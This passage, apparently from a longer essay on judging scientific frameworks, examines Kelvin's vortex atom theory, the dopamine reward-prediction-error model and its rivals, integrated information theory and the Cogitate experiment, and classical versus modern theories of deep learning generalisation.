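Later physicists derived the same effect without caloric, so predicting it was not a success for caloric itself. A successful prediction supports only the assumptions it depends on. A reviewer can therefore ask a framework's proponents to mark which assumptions each success relied on, and then try replacing them one at a time. Maxwell did this with his own theory when he removed the idle wheels.

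### Atoms as rings in a perfect fluid

Kelvin also proposed one of the most ambitious frameworks of the century, which described all matter as whirls in a fluid. *The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) covers its history from 1867 to about 1898.

Many chemists at the time pictured atoms as tiny, perfectly hard bodies. Kelvin thought this explained nothing, because it accounted for the properties of matter by giving atoms the same properties. He also couldn't see how a hard body would produce a spectrum, the set of sharply defined colours of light that each element emits when hot.

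The mathematics came from Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1858 had studied whirls in a perfect fluid, meaning one without any friction. He proved three things about a vortex tube, which is a thin thread of rotating fluid:

- It has no loose ends inside the fluid. It either closes into a ring or ends at the fluid's boundary.
- Nothing that happens in the fluid can create or destroy it.
- Its cross-section multiplied by its speed of rotation stays the same. If the tube stretches to half its cross-section, it spins twice as fast.

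In January 1867 the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed Kelvin how to make smoke rings. Daniel Silver, a mathematician who rebuilt the apparatus, describes it in American Scientist (2006) as a wooden box full of fumes from ammonia and acid, with a round hole at one end and a tightly stretched towel at the other. When Tait hit the towel, rings flew out of the hole and quivered like rubber. Within weeks Kelvin told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that atoms were vortex rings in a perfect fluid that fills all space.

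The idea was attractive partly because a vortex ring in such a fluid would last forever, as atoms seemed to. A knotted ring could never come undone, and two linked rings could never separate, so the different knots and links might be the different elements. Rings also vibrate, which might explain spectra. The yellow light of sodium consists of two lines very close together, and Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom was a pair of linked rings of nearly equal size. But he had chosen two rings because there were two lines, so the lines were not evidence for the rings.

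In an 1875 encyclopaedia article, Maxwell praised the vortex atom theory for leaving its users so little freedom. The fluid had only inertia, constant density and perfect mobility. Supporters of other atomic theories could invent a new force whenever an observation required one, but in this theory the laws of fluid motion determined everything once the vortex ring was moving. It is hard to imagine a more stringent theory by the standards Kitcher later set for argument patterns. Maxwell added that the mathematical difficulties were "enormous".

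### Spectra, gases, chemistry and gravity

Tait soon found a problem with the spectra. A simple ring has only a few slow vibrations close together in pitch, so an atom with many visible lines would have to be a complicated knot. In 1877 he asked what had then happened to all the simpler atoms, and why there were so few elements. In the 1880s William Hicks found that rings with a hollow core could vibrate in so many ways that they could reproduce almost any spectrum, which meant that almost no spectrum could be evidence against them.

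The vortex atom's many vibrations also caused a problem in the theory of gases. According to the standard theory of heat, energy spreads evenly over all the ways a molecule can move. Maxwell pointed out in 1877 that a vortex atom has infinitely many ways to move. It would turn all its energy of motion into internal vibration, and a gas of such atoms would absorb heat without limit. The usual theory of gases also got heat capacities wrong, but by much less.

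J. J. Thomson, a young Cambridge physicist unrelated to Kelvin, worked out a vortex theory of gases in 1883. He replied to Maxwell by denying that energy spreads evenly. He also found that a vortex ring grows and slows down as it gains energy, so the atoms of a hot gas should move more slowly than those of a cold one. Osborne Reynolds, an expert on fluids who reviewed the work that year, saw that this would make sound travel more slowly in a warmer gas, because sound can't travel faster than the molecules carry it. But sound travels faster in warmer air, at about 331 metres per second at 0 degrees and about 387 at 100 degrees.

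Thomson did have one success with gases, deriving a small departure from the ideal gas law in the direction experiments had found. However, Johannes van der Waals had already explained such departures in 1873 by assuming that ordinary molecules take up room and attract each other.

In chemistry, Thomson treated an atom as a group of linked rings and took the number of rings as the number of bonds the atom could form. He calculated that up to six vortices spaced evenly round a circle are stable but seven are not, so no atom in a gas should combine with more than six others. This limit matched what chemists knew, and the only example with six was tungsten chloride. The limit is the best candidate for a result that nobody put in, though a single whole number is rather weak evidence. The theory also implied that nitrogen and phosphorus form only one bond, which chemists knew to be false.

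Thomson's account of how iodine molecules split when heated agreed well with measurements. But as Kragh points out, his equations didn't depend specifically on vortex atoms. Thomson himself said that much of a related argument would hold under any theory of gases. Such agreement can't support a framework, because the calculation doesn't depend on the framework's distinctive assumption.

Gravity was the most obvious gap in the vortex atom theory. Kelvin tried to revive an eighteenth-century theory in which tiny particles fly about in all directions and push bodies together, with vortex rings as the particles. Maxwell doubted that bodies could stay cool under the bombardment. Hicks proposed that hollow atoms attract each other by pulsating, but his theory also implied a kind of matter that ordinary matter repels, which nobody had observed.

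Supporters responded to most of these failures by changing the vortex from a simple ring to a hollow ring, a ring with a dense core, a sphere or a spiral. In 1896 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald calculated that, with thin rings, a mercury atom would have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, which was far too much. He suggested thick rings or worm-like vortices instead. The theory, in Kragh's words, "explained too much – and therefore too little", because physicists could choose a new shape whenever an observation required one. Maxwell had been glad that the original theory excluded this freedom.

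Kelvin gave up vortex atoms around 1887. He had failed for years to prove that even the simplest ring was stable, and had come to believe that it wasn't. He also saw no way to derive magnetism or gravity from the theory. J. J. Thomson had dropped it by about 1890, and in 1898 Hicks published the last attempt to develop it. No single experiment refuted the theory, and Kragh describes its end as "abandonment by exhaustion".

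### Do knots and fluid mechanics justify the effort?

Work on vortex atoms produced useful and lasting results. It led Kelvin to his circulation theorem, which condenses Helmholtz's results into the statement that the total rotation around a loop of moving fluid stays constant. The theorem is still basic to the study of fluids. Tait started classifying knots in 1876, hoping to match them with the elements, and his tables helped to found a branch of mathematics. By 2006, according to American Scientist, knot theory had produced thousands of papers in a decade and had uses in genetics and quantum mechanics. After discovering the electron in 1897, J. J. Thomson adapted his calculations for rings of vortices to rings of electrons.

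The effort also took few resources. Kragh counts rather more than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists who worked on vortices in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. They needed little more than paper, and other researchers kept studying gases and spectra in different ways.

But vortex atoms deserve only part of the credit for this mathematics. Helmholtz had proved his theorems nine years before Kelvin's proposal, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had found a formula for how two closed curves wind around each other in 1833. Mathematicians would probably have arrived at much of the rest without vortex atoms, perhaps later. The by-products also soon became independent of the atoms. The second and third parts of Tait's work on knots, published in 1884 and 1885, don't mention them.

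Tait and Balfour Stewart were already defending the theory this way in 1881, writing that vortex atoms might at least be valuable for improving mathematical methods. This is a reasonable argument for paying mathematicians to study knots and vortices, since other mathematicians can judge the theorems, but a poor one for paying physicists to keep explaining matter with vortices. Anyone who defends a framework by its by-products should be able to name some that already exist, and should accept that people may then value it only as mathematics.

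### Could anyone have known at the time?

Warning signs are easy to find in a theory known to have failed. A critic might say that these three cases appear here because their outcomes are known, and that a reviewer in 1880 would have found both Maxwell's and Kelvin's theories unfinished, mathematically difficult and short of experimental support.

One way to avoid hindsight is to use only what people had published or written in letters by about 1885. In its first years, Maxwell's theory had produced a number that could have been badly wrong but wasn't. The vortex atom theory was 18 years old and had produced no comparable number. It had one modest success in chemistry and had clearly failed on heat capacities, the speed of sound and nitrogen. A reviewer at the time could have seen this difference without knowing about electrons or quantum mechanics.

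Several physicists saw problems with the vortex atom theory at the time. In 1867 Maxwell joked to Tait that Kelvin was trying to spin the chains of destiny out of a fluid, as a man might try to spin ropes out of sand. In 1873 Maxwell complained about the slow progress and wondered whether "the multiplication of symbols" had stopped the development of ideas. Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists would have to reject the theory at once if somebody showed that it couldn't explain gravity. In 1881 Kelvin himself called it a dream until it could explain chemical affinity, electricity, magnetism and gravitation. In 1883 Reynolds concluded from the speed of sound that the verdict "must be against the vortex atom theory".

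Supporters of the vortex atom theory tended to praise its promise and beauty. Oliver Lodge wrote in 1883 that one might almost say it deserved to be true. They blamed its failures on unfinished mathematics. Kelvin did so in 1872, and so did Tait in 1876, when he guessed that the general collision of two rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. Hicks made the same argument in 1895. The mathematics was hard, but supporters could offer that excuse equally well in any year, so it gave funders no reason to expect the next decade to be better. Kragh sees similar hopes in string theory.

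The harder part of the objection is that successful theories have failures too. The ordinary kinetic theory of gases also gave the wrong heat capacity for gases such as nitrogen, and in 1885 nobody could explain why. If one wrong number were enough to reject a framework, physicists would have had to drop this theory as well. But in 1860 Maxwell had deduced from it that the viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flowing, hardly depends on its density. He found this hard to believe, then confirmed it by experiment within a few years. Reviewers who compared the two theories' successes as well as their failures would have had good reason to keep the ordinary one.

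Expertise didn't guarantee good judgment. Kelvin was among the best physicists of his time and knew both Maxwell's theory and vortex atoms as well as anyone, but he remained highly critical of Maxwell's theory and spent some twenty years hoping that his own vortex theory would work out. A written list of what each theory had produced might have guided him better than his sense of which was more satisfying.

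These examples do not show how often such a list would mislead. Carnot's book attracted little attention for years, and its prediction about freezing water came 25 years after publication, so a strict reviewer in 1835 might have dismissed the book. Measuring the list's reliability would require applying it to many frameworks whose success is still undecided, recording the scores, and comparing them with the outcomes a decade or two later.

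## Setting rival frameworks against each other: two cases from neuroscience

The evidence against vortex atoms looked strongest when they were compared with the ordinary kinetic theory of gases, which had its own failures but better successes. Researchers can plan such a comparison through what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Before anyone collects data, supporters of two rival frameworks agree on an experiment and on the results that would contradict each framework.

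The agreement has to come first because researchers can usually make their theory fit a result afterwards, and can choose methods that suit it. According to Mudrik (2025), the methods of a consciousness study are enough to predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results.

Two cases from neuroscience show what comparing rival frameworks can achieve. In the first, an equation described nerve cells so specifically that rivals could easily disagree with it. In the second, two camps followed proper procedure throughout but still disagree about what they learned.

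### Reward prediction error

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can use rewards to improve its predictions and choices. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced one of its basic methods, temporal difference learning, which they based partly on experiments with animals. The learner keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come and corrects it using the reward prediction error,

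δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

where r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that γ is 1 and a drop of juice is worth 1:

- If the juice comes as a complete surprise, V is 0 before and after it, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = +1.
- If the animal fully expects the juice, V is 1 just before it and 0 afterwards, so δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- If the animal expects the juice and it doesn't come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

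A light that reliably precedes the juice also produces an error. When the light comes on unexpectedly, V rises from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = +1, although the animal hasn't received any juice yet.

The learner then moves its prediction by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is 0.2, the first drop of juice raises the prediction to 0.2, the next error is 0.8, and the prediction rises to 0.36. Learning stops when the error reaches zero. This explains an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer causes any error.

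*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this error with recordings from dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that researchers already connected with reward. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice would have come.

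The sign of the response matters because other plausible accounts of these neurons imply a different pattern:

| What the neurons might signal | Unexpected juice | Expected juice | Missing juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Burst | Burst | No change |
| Surprise, good or bad | Burst | No change | Burst |
| Reward prediction error | Burst | No change | Pause |

The recordings match the last row. Their timing rules out other explanations too, because the pause came more than a second after the light, and nothing happened around the monkey then that could have caused it. In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998), the neurons also fired when the reward came at an unexpected time.

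Some of the recordings were older than the model, so the comparison was not a forecast. But Sutton and Barto hadn't used recordings of dopamine neurons to build their method, so the match resembles Maxwell's calculation of the speed of light, which reproduced a known value that he hadn't put into his theory. Schultz and colleagues also made new predictions. For example, if several cues precede a reward, the burst should move to the earliest reliable one, and leaving out a middle cue should cause a pause.

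The model's account of timing was much less secure. It needed a separate adjustable weight for each moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods. The neurons also responded to new stimuli the first few times they were presented, and these responses did not obviously signal an error in predicting reward.

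According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague recalled that journals rejected the initial study on primates seven times before it appeared in 1996.

### Later challenges to the prediction error

In the original account, all dopamine neurons signal roughly the same error. Will Dabney and colleagues extended this account in 2020. They proposed that some dopamine neurons respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones, so that together they encode a range of possible rewards. This is called distributional coding.

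Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A learner that weights positive and negative errors equally settles on a prediction of 5. If it gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones, its prediction V settles where 3(10 − V) = V, at 7.5. With the weights reversed, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 should therefore make a neuron with the higher prediction pause and one with the lower prediction fire, whereas the original account implies that neither responds. Dabney and colleagues found such differences between neurons in mice.

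Huijeong Jeong and colleagues raised a more fundamental challenge in 2022. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to whatever preceded it, and that dopamine signals a likely cause of reward rather than a prediction error. Looking back and looking forward can give very different results. If a bell rings before every meal but also at nine other times for each meal, every meal follows a bell, but only one bell in ten is followed by a meal. Their model, ANCCR, produces signals that often resemble prediction errors, so it can account for much of the older evidence.

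Later experiments have tried to separate the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards. Suppose 50 rewards follow a light, and experimenters then add 50 more that don't. The light now precedes only half of all rewards, whether the extra ones come without warning or after a sound. A simple backward-looking learner should lose confidence in the light equally in both cases. A forward-looking learner should lose more when the extra rewards come without warning, because it then expects more reward even without the light. Qian and colleagues found this second pattern and concluded that the animals were forward-looking learners.

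*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, replies that animals may have treated the two cues as similar. If so, every reward in the group with the sound still followed "a cue", which would protect the association with the light. Other experiments have found that animals generalise in this way. But the paper added this assumption after the result was known, so the result shouldn't count for either side until someone measures how much these animals generalise.

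Another challenge came a month later. In the simplest temporal difference models, learning depends on how many times an animal experiences the cue and the reward together. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that learning per reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. If animals that get a reward every minute need 100 rewards to learn, for instance, animals that get one every ten minutes should need only about 10. The total training time stayed the same even when the number of rewards varied twentyfold. Modellers could give the temporal difference method a learning rate that depends on the interval, but that would assume the result they wanted to explain. In the backward-looking account, this proportionality follows from Bayes' rule.

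Nobody has settled this dispute yet. Even if the prediction error turns out to be the wrong interpretation of dopamine, the equation has helped experimenters ask precise questions for almost thirty years. Any replacement has to reproduce the burst, the missing burst and the pause.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, or IIT, is a mathematical theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Most theories in the field start from the brain and ask which of its processes produce experience. Tononi starts from statements about experience that he considers self-evident, which he calls axioms, and asks what a physical system must be like to satisfy them. The axioms are that experience exists and has five further properties:

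- Intrinsicality. An experience exists for the one who has it, so the system must have causes and effects within itself.
- Information. Each experience is specific, so the system's present state must pick out a specific cause and effect.
- Integration. An experience is a whole, so the system's causes and effects must not reduce to those of its separate parts.
- Exclusion. An experience has definite limits, so among overlapping systems only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.
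- Composition. An experience has structure, such as a face on the left of a picture, so the system's parts and their combinations must have causes and effects too.

Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out an odd consequence of exclusion. If people in a group communicated so intensively that the group had more integrated information than any member, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious.

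Phi, written φ or Φ, is the amount of integrated information. This example uses a simplified version of an early definition. Two switches can each be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely, and at each tick each switch copies the other. You can work out the pair's previous state from its present state, which gives 2 bits of information. But you can't learn anything about one switch's previous state from its own present state, so the separate parts give 0 bits and phi is 2. If each switch keeps its own state instead, each gives 1 bit on its own, so the parts account for all the information and phi is 0.

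In larger systems, a researcher has to find the division into parts that makes the least difference. Ten elements can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. The 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* can be divided in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The researcher would also need to know what every neuron would do after every possible state of the brain, including states that never occur. The calculation would then have to be repeated for every set of elements that might be the conscious one. Nobody can do this for a brain, even approximately, so IIT's supporters rely on indirect arguments about which parts of the brain probably have high phi.

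### The conscious grid

Researchers can estimate phi for large systems if the systems are simple and regular. In 2014, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson used such estimates to attack the theory in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, after the physicist Max Tegmark challenged him to support his doubts with a calculation. One of Aaronson's examples was a circuit that decodes Reed–Solomon codes, which CD players use to correct errors caused by scratches. If the circuit were large enough, its phi would exceed that of a human brain.

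An even simpler example is a flat square grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Dividing a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates into halves cuts about 1,000 connections, and halving a grid twice as wide cuts about twice as many. Phi therefore grows roughly with the grid's width, without limit. The version of phi that Aaronson analysed favours divisions into parts of similar size, so the option of cutting off one corner doesn't keep phi low. A sufficiently large grid should therefore be more conscious than any person, even if it does nothing useful.

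Tononi answered with a 14-page reply, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*, which Aaronson published and discussed in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious but argued that our intuitions about which things are conscious aren't reliable enough to refute a theory. Even someone looking at a blank wall experiences an extended space full of locations and relations between them, and Tononi thinks the grid-like parts of the visual cortex are well suited to producing this experience.

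His answer is consistent, and scientists have often had to give up intuitions. But if we give up our intuitions about consciousness, it is unclear what remains to test the theory with. Aaronson (2019) points out in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that we have no independent consciousness meter to calibrate a theory's predictions against. Early users of thermometers could calibrate them against the fixed points of boiling and freezing water. For consciousness, the fixed points are cases on which nearly everybody agrees, such as that an awake adult is conscious and a CD player isn't. We can trust a theory over some of these judgments if it has succeeded enough elsewhere, but IIT can't gain that trust by predicting brain measurements from phi, because nobody can calculate phi for a brain.

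The grid tests phi much as the brick wall tested mutual information. A supporter who rejects this test should propose another that the definition could fail.

### The Cogitate experiment

IIT's main rival in the largest test so far was global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known proponent is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and makes it available to many areas at once. Supporters call this amplification "ignition" and think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important for it. IIT's supporters expect consciousness to depend mainly on areas at the back, because neurons there have dense local connections arranged in grids.

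Researchers from both camps worked with a neutral group called the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results from 256 participants in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Tononi and Dehaene were both co-authors, but neither camp collected or analysed the data.

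Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, so two of the four categories were irrelevant to the task. This helped separate seeing a picture from using it to make a decision.

The consortium measured brain activity in three ways because each method has different weaknesses. Functional MRI (120 people) shows where activity changes, but slowly. Magnetoencephalography (102 people) records the brain's magnetic fields quickly but locates their sources less precisely. Electrodes inside the skull (34 people with epilepsy) are quick and precise but cover only parts of the brain. For the first two methods, the researchers used a third of the data to refine the analysis and the rest to run the test.

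The three main predictions and results were as follows:

| Question | IIT | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what someone sees? | Best at the back; adding prefrontal signals doesn't help | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Face or object in both; orientation reliably only at the back; adding prefrontal signals didn't help |
| What happens while a picture stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Brief prefrontal ignition when it appears and again when it disappears | Lasting activity at some sites at the back; prefrontal response only when it appeared |
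| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Neither pattern, on the measure agreed in advance |

The worst result for the workspace theory was the missing ignition when a picture disappeared. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the picture's appearance and its disappearance. The method was probably not at fault, since the same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas. Researchers also couldn't tell from prefrontal activity which face or object a picture showed, although participants plainly saw it.

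The most serious failure for IIT was the absence of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. IIT's prediction about duration held, but only 25 of 657 electrodes there stayed active as long as the picture was visible, and information about the orientation of faces faded after half a second. The researchers later added another measure of connectivity, which showed brief links between prefrontal and visual areas in the electrode recordings, as workspace theorists had predicted. This result counts for less than the failure on the agreed measure because the added measure was exploratory.

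### How the two camps responded

IIT's supporters wrote in the supplement that the results agreed with their overall claim about the back of the brain. They blamed the missing synchrony mainly on sparse electrodes, since the early visual areas contained only 12, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This objection is reasonable, and the consortium mentions it too. They also objected that the analysis had included electrodes that were not active for the whole period, but Ferrante and colleagues report that restricting it to active electrodes gave similar results. Finally, they suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, which would be a new prediction that needs new data.

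*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) notes that workspace theorists have also published their own reading of the results. They could argue that participants had no reason to pay attention to a picture disappearing, so its disappearance may not have entered the workspace. But the screen visibly went blank, and the consortium argues that such a clear change in experience should have updated the workspace somehow. The workspace camp had accepted the prediction before the experiment, so such a defence also needs independent evidence.

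Neither camp gave up its theory. The agreed rules made this easy because the experiment tested only each theory's claims about the brain, so theorists could change which brain areas or signals they considered important and keep the rest. Ferrante and colleagues say so, and explain that current methods can hardly test the mathematical or computational core of either theory directly.

### The charge of pseudoscience

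In September 2023, after the consortium announced its first results but before it published the full paper in *Nature*, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to an excerpt in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they complained that the experiment tested only "hand-picked auxiliary components", many of them shared with other theories or already known to be true. They also worried about the theory's implications, for example that some plants might be conscious.

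The argument continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. The critics explained their objections at greater length, and Tononi's group replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", as Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argued that the accusation exposed a crisis in the dominant view that consciousness depends on what a system computes. In a third comment, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the accusation and looked for constructive lessons in the dispute.

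The critics were right about what the experiment tested. But the same limitation applies to the workspace theory, which they did not call pseudoscience, so the limitation alone can't justify the label. The better argument against IIT is that its central quantity can't be calculated for brains, and its supporters accept the strange results where it can be estimated. That is a good reason to doubt the theory and fund it cautiously. The word "pseudoscience" adds little to this argument, and it fits poorly with people who wrote down predictions, let others test them and published a failure.

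### What a contest can settle

Numbers show how much depends on Oberauer and Lewandowsky's point about loose links between theories and experiments. Suppose a reviewer starts with a probability of 0.5 that IIT's core is true. If the core makes some observation 95% likely, and the observation would otherwise be 50% likely, then failing to find it lowers the reviewer's probability to

0.05/(0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 0.09.

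If the core makes the observation only 60% likely, because the prediction also depends on doubtful assumptions about brain anatomy, the same failure lowers the probability only to

0.40/(0.40 + 0.50) ≈ 0.44.

Successes provide weaker evidence in the same way. In the second case, finding the observation would raise the probability only to about 0.55. The figures are made up, but they show why a large and careful experiment could barely change either camp's confidence in its theory. More participants would make the observation more certain without connecting it more closely to the theory.

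A prediction also has to distinguish the theory from its rivals. Some higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents it to itself, share the workspace theory's prediction about prefrontal content. Several other theories share IIT's claim about the back of the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude that the experiment tested classes of predictions more than individual theories. For the same reason, a contest between two theories can't test what both assume. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's impasse to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, both theories could be mistaken, and a contest between them wouldn't reveal it.

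Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen drew a harsher conclusion in *Neuron* in October 2026, arguing that grand theories have contributed less than careful experiments, as described in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026). Their main example is a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state. When Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain responded like those of healthy volunteers. The team tried this to find out whether a scan could reveal awareness that doctors had missed, not because a grand theory had led them to it.

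The example shows that the field can make important discoveries without choosing a theory of consciousness. Contests between theories can also be useful. Cogitate produced a large public dataset and some surprising findings that any theory now has to explain, including the lack of a prefrontal response when a picture disappears. Researchers who reject both theories can use these findings. But a funder who hopes to learn which theory is true should ask for tests closer to the theories' central claims.

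Some newer projects repeat the first approach with better instruments. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from more places in the brain. Better coverage could answer the objection about sparse electrodes, but it wouldn't make the predictions follow more closely from phi.

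A project called Intrepid tests a claim closer to IIT's core. According to Tononi's theory, space feels extended because of how neurons are connected, whether or not they are firing. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from January 2026, describes an experiment using the blind spot, the small part of each eye's visual field where the retina has no receptors. If IIT is right, differences in connectivity there should distort perceived space even without neural activity. The rival account comes from predictive processing, the family of theories for which Samara wrote her checklist.

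This is a better test of IIT because the prediction depends on the theory's distinctive claim that silent neurons can matter. It still relies on a bridging assumption about how connections near the blind spot affect perceived distances. Before the results arrive, IIT's supporters could say how confident they are in that assumption and which claims they would give up if the distortion didn't appear.

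## Finding where an idealised framework holds: theories of deep learning

A framework can have correct theorems and good predictions and still mislead people who use it outside its range of validity. Newton's mechanics gives a body's kinetic energy as ½mv². At a tenth of the speed of light this is less than 1% too low, but at nine tenths the true energy is about 3.2 times the Newtonian value. Physicists can't find this error from the formula alone. They know where the formula becomes unreliable because relativity gives the size of the error and because they can measure v.

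A young field usually has no better theory against which to calculate an idealised framework's error, but its researchers can still examine the framework's premises. For each premise a result depends on, they can look for a quantity that measures how closely a real system meets it, then find out how the result changes with that quantity. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a good place to practise this, because several of its theories consist of correct theorems about networks that differ from the ones engineers use.

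### A guarantee for classes of low capacity

Statistical learning theory is the classical account of when a low error on training examples indicates a low error on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved its central theorem in 1971. They assumed that training and test examples are independent random draws from the same source, and that the learner picks one function from some class. For a neural network, the class contains every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

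The theorem depends on the capacity of the class. The best-known measure of capacity is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The rule "everything to the right of this mark is positive" can label a single point either way, depending on where the mark goes. With two points, no mark makes the left one positive and the right one negative, so the capacity is 1. Capacity can differ greatly from the number of adjustable settings. The curves sin(αx) have one setting, α, and infinite capacity, because a fast enough oscillation can fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

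Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, gives the typical form of the bound. With high probability, every function in the class satisfies

test error − training error < √(capacity / number of examples),

apart from constants and slowly growing factors. With a capacity of 100 and 50,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.045. A classifier that gets 3% of its training examples wrong should then get at most about 7.5% of new ones wrong. With a capacity of 1,000,000 and the same examples, the right-hand side is 4.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound no longer excludes anything. Getting it down to 0.05 would take 400 million examples.

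The quantity to check is therefore the ratio of capacity to examples, and large networks were clearly outside the useful range. Many statisticians went further and concluded that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will typically do badly on new data, a view Belkin quotes from a popular textbook. The theorem doesn't imply this, because a learner can do well on a particular source of data even when its class has too much capacity for a guarantee covering every possible source. The statistician Leo Breiman was already asking in 1995 why networks with so many parameters didn't overfit.

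### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the classical explanations with a simple experiment. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and replaced every label with a random one. Then they trained ordinary networks on both versions. These results are for training without regularisation, the usual name for methods that discourage overfitting:

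| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Inception networks scan an image with small filters, whereas the plain network connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks had memorised the random labels and learned nothing that helped with new images. A larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels on more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, even though the researchers hadn't adjusted the training settings.

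Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For the 50,000 photographs, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights. The small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

The training procedure that fit the true labels also fit random ones, so the classical explanation can no longer be defended by arguing that training only ever reaches a small, low-capacity part of the class. The two runs also used the same network and number of examples, yet the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. An explanation based only on what the runs had in common can't account for that difference.

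Regularisation didn't explain the result either. Inception's test accuracy was 89% with two common methods and 86% with neither, so they helped, but the network generalised fairly well without them.

The experiment refuted the explanation that networks generalise because their class has low capacity, but not the theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that it couldn't have refuted the theorem, since the theorem is mathematics and these networks don't meet its premises.

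The experiment also didn't rule out bounds that depend on the training data. Such a bound covers only the functions that fit the data well, which may be a much smaller set. Belkin notes that these bounds can still be informative when the true labels contain little noise, but they can't work in general for a learner that fits noisy data perfectly. Suppose a tenth of all labels, in both training and test data, are wrong at random. No classifier can then get below 10% error on new labels, so if its training error is zero, its test error is at least 10 percentage points higher, however many examples it is trained on. A bound on that gap can't be correct if it shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Belkin thinks later experiments on kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, make even data-dependent explanations implausible.

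### Simplicity without a theorem

Many theorists now suggest that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. They can prove this for linear models. Suppose a model has two weights and the data require only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The pairs (2, 0), (3, −1) and (1, 1) all fit. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest, changes both weights equally here. If both start at zero, they reach (1, 1), which has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares, of any pair that fits.

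Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap. The classical theorem connects the capacity of a class of functions to test error, but the newer accounts are about single functions, and no theorem connects a single function's low norm or short description to a small test error. Whether a description is short also depends on the language used to write it. Because both accounts use the word "simple", the old theorem can seem to support the new claim. Treating it as support is the same kind of mistake as expecting binned mutual information to behave like information.

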